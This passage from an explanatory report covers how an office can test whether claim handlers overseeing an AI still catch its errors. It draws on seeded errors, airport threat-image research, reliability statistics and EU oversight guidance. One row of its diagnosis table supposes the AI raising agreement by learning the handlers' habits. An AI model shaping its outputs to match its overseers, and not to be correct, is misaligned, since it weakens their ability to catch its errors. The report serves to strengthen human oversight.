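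The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more false threats did better in these tests. A TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the hidden item. But officers found 79% of the hidden items, a smaller share than they found of the false threats. An office should likewise use its catch rate to compare quarters, and should not assume that handlers catch the same share of the AI's real errors.

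Measuring an individual's score reliably takes many tests. *Reliability* is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. In the first half-year, it took 93 false threats per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 false threats per officer in the first half-year and 324 in the last, probably because most officers were by then scoring so high that their scores differed little.

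The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how reliability changes with the number of tests, and it fitted the airport's data well:

*r*₂ = *kr*₁/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

where *r*₁ is the known reliability and *r*₂ the reliability of a test *k* times as long. Suppose 20 handlers share 200 seeded errors, so that each gets ten. If they differ from one another as the officers did in the first half-year, *k* is 10/93 and the reliability is about 0.2. Four fifths of the variation between their scores would be luck. The office could monitor its overall catch rate with 200 seeded errors, but it shouldn't rank or discipline anyone on the results.

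The officers' average score rose over the four years. They may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the test images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell which. An office that reuses its seeded errors could therefore see a steady catch rate while handlers check real claims less and less.

Some images of false threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of the images, and 34% of those showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

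These clues seem to have inflated the scores only a little. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave the same images to 83 other officers, who more easily found threats that lay at an odd angle to the surrounding items. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the share of threats that officers miss at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

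### Whether planted errors make people more vigilant

Airports use images of false threats to measure and improve officers' attention. *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, explains that the images help the agency evaluate individual officers and keep them "focused and attentive".

Experiments partly support the claim about attention. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people missed fewer rare targets when researchers inserted test cases and gave feedback after each one. The benefit depended mainly on how closely the test targets resembled the real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce missed targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also led people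 to report more targets that weren't there.

Planted cases may add less where a second person already checks the work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over double screening. Double screening is a strong baseline, so this result doesn't rule out that planted cases help someone who works alone.

Seeded errors can therefore change the behaviour they measure. An office that plants them and tells handlers the results may have a higher catch rate than it would without the programme. To find out, it could plant more errors for some randomly chosen teams than for others, and have auditors count how many of the AI's real errors each team missed.

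Feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system reports that a bag contained no false threat, officers may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, a handler who questions a refusal might drop a sound objection after learning that the refusal wasn't a test.

### The same rise in agreement with two different catch rates

Suppose a larger insurer handles 10,000 claims a quarter and adds 200 seeded errors, about 2% of the total. (Airports typically add false threats to 1–4% of bags.) Over a year, agreement on the ordinary claims rises from 93% to 96%. The table gives two invented results for the seeded errors.

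| | First quarter | Fourth quarter, catch rate falls | Fourth quarter, catch rate holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on ordinary claims | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Seeded errors caught, of 200 | 124 (62%) | 82 (41%) | 120 (60%) |

In the first result, the catch rate falls by 21 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.41 × 0.59/200) = 0.049

or about 5 points. The fall is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the true fall is probably between 11 and 31 points. This assumes that each seeded error is a separate test of similar difficulty. If the fourth quarter's errors were simply harder to spot, the catch rate would fall even if handlers checked just as well. The insurer can guard against this by preparing one large pool of errors in advance and drawing each quarter's set from it at random, without reusing any.

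In the second result, the catch rate falls by two points, with the same standard error. Anything from a 12-point fall to an 8-point rise would fit the data, so they don't prove that checking stayed the same, but they do make a 21-point fall very unlikely. The insurer should therefore look for another explanation. If the AI's error rate had halved from 8% to 4%, handlers who still caught 62% of its errors would correct it in 2.5% of claims instead of 5%, which would account for 2.5 of the three points.

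The catch rate can fall without making final decisions much worse. Suppose the AI still gets 800 of the 10,000 claims wrong, and handlers catch its real errors as often as the seeded ones.

| Claims per quarter | First quarter | Fourth quarter, catch rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 700 | 400 |
| AI errors corrected | 496 | 328 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 204 | 72 |
| AI errors missed | 304 | 472 |
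| Wrong final decisions | 508 | 544 |

Handlers miss 168 more errors but overturn 132 fewer correct recommendations, so wrong decisions rise by only 36, well within the margin of error. The insurer may still have a serious problem if the missed errors are wrongful refusals and the avoided overrides would have caused only small overpayments. The tests on correct recommendations would show whether handlers had become less likely to overturn them.

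### Matching the results to likely causes

This table sets out what an office might conclude from all the results together.

| Agreement | Catch rate | Unaided skill | AI accuracy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Steady | Steady | Staff check less or defer more |
| Up | Down | Down | Steady | Staff have lost skill |
| Up | Steady | Steady | Up | The AI has improved |
| Up | Steady | Steady | Steady | Staff overturn fewer correct recommendations, or the AI has learned their habits |
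| Steady | Down | Steady | Down | Staff are missing the AI's new errors |
| Down | Steady | Steady | Down | Staff have noticed that the AI is worse |

AI accuracy has to be measured against answers that people settled without seeing the AI's recommendations. Blind first readings help separate the two causes in the fourth row. The independent match rate rises if the AI has learned the handlers' habits, but stays level if the handlers' first answers are the same as before and they have learned when to defer to the AI.

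In the fifth row, the AI makes twice as many errors and handlers catch half the share they did before, so they correct it just as often. An office that looked only at agreement would miss both changes.

### Reading time and opened files

An office could save money by tracking how long handlers spend on each claim and which documents they open. Both can give some indication of whether handlers are checking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and miss a larger share of the targets.

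But people can also work faster without missing more. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month study of airport officers who examined images for up to an hour at a time. The officers got faster as each session went on, but the share of threats they found fell only when they had many images to examine per minute. A manager who judged them by speed alone would have wrongly inferred a problem in the quieter sessions too.

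Counting opened files can instead overstate how much people check, since they sometimes look at evidence without taking it in. Both measures also become less useful once staff know that managers are watching the numbers, because a handler can leave a file open without reading it.

An office can use planted errors to test whether the share of repair estimates that handlers open is worth tracking. Suppose handlers catch 70% of planted errors when they open the estimate and 10% when they don't. The share they open is then a reasonable warning sign between tests. If they catch about half either way, the office can stop tracking it. The office should repeat the comparison from time to time, because handlers may start opening estimates out of habit.

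### What public bodies ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The article does not require anyone to measure over time whether these people still catch the system's errors.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) argues that both the AI Act and the EU's general data protection law neglect the quality of human oversight.

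The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to asking for the tests described here. Its September 2025 brief, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, recommends regular outside audits of how far staff depend on automated decisions, and cites VioGén's 95% agreement rate as a reason for concern. It suggests that auditors examine whether people should record their own judgement before seeing the system's. It also recommends simulated anomalies, with airport threat images as the example, and calls for standard measures of how well human oversight works. But the brief doesn't interpret the law or require anyone to measure anything.

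Some of the EDPS's evidence is weaker than it sounds. The EDPS cites Bahner and colleagues' experiment for the claim that experiencing failures in training can reduce automation bias, but the training in that experiment did not reduce commission errors.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is more specific. It asks institutions to test staff periodically without the system, to insert anomalies regularly where this harms nobody, and to record how accurately and quickly staff respond. It also lists error detection and override frequency as possible performance indicators for managers to review periodically. These steps would measure performance over time, but the EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance.

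The checklist is written for EU institutions, though the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond them. In guidance from July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An office could test this with seeded errors that a handler can detect only from evidence the AI never processed, such as a letter from the claimant.

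Airport security has firmer rules. Under EU regulation, officers at many airports who find too few false threats must retrain and pass an image test before they return to screening. The airport data that Buser and colleagues analysed are a rare published record of tests with planted threats over several years. Anthropic's published test with a planted dangerous command covered only single sessions.
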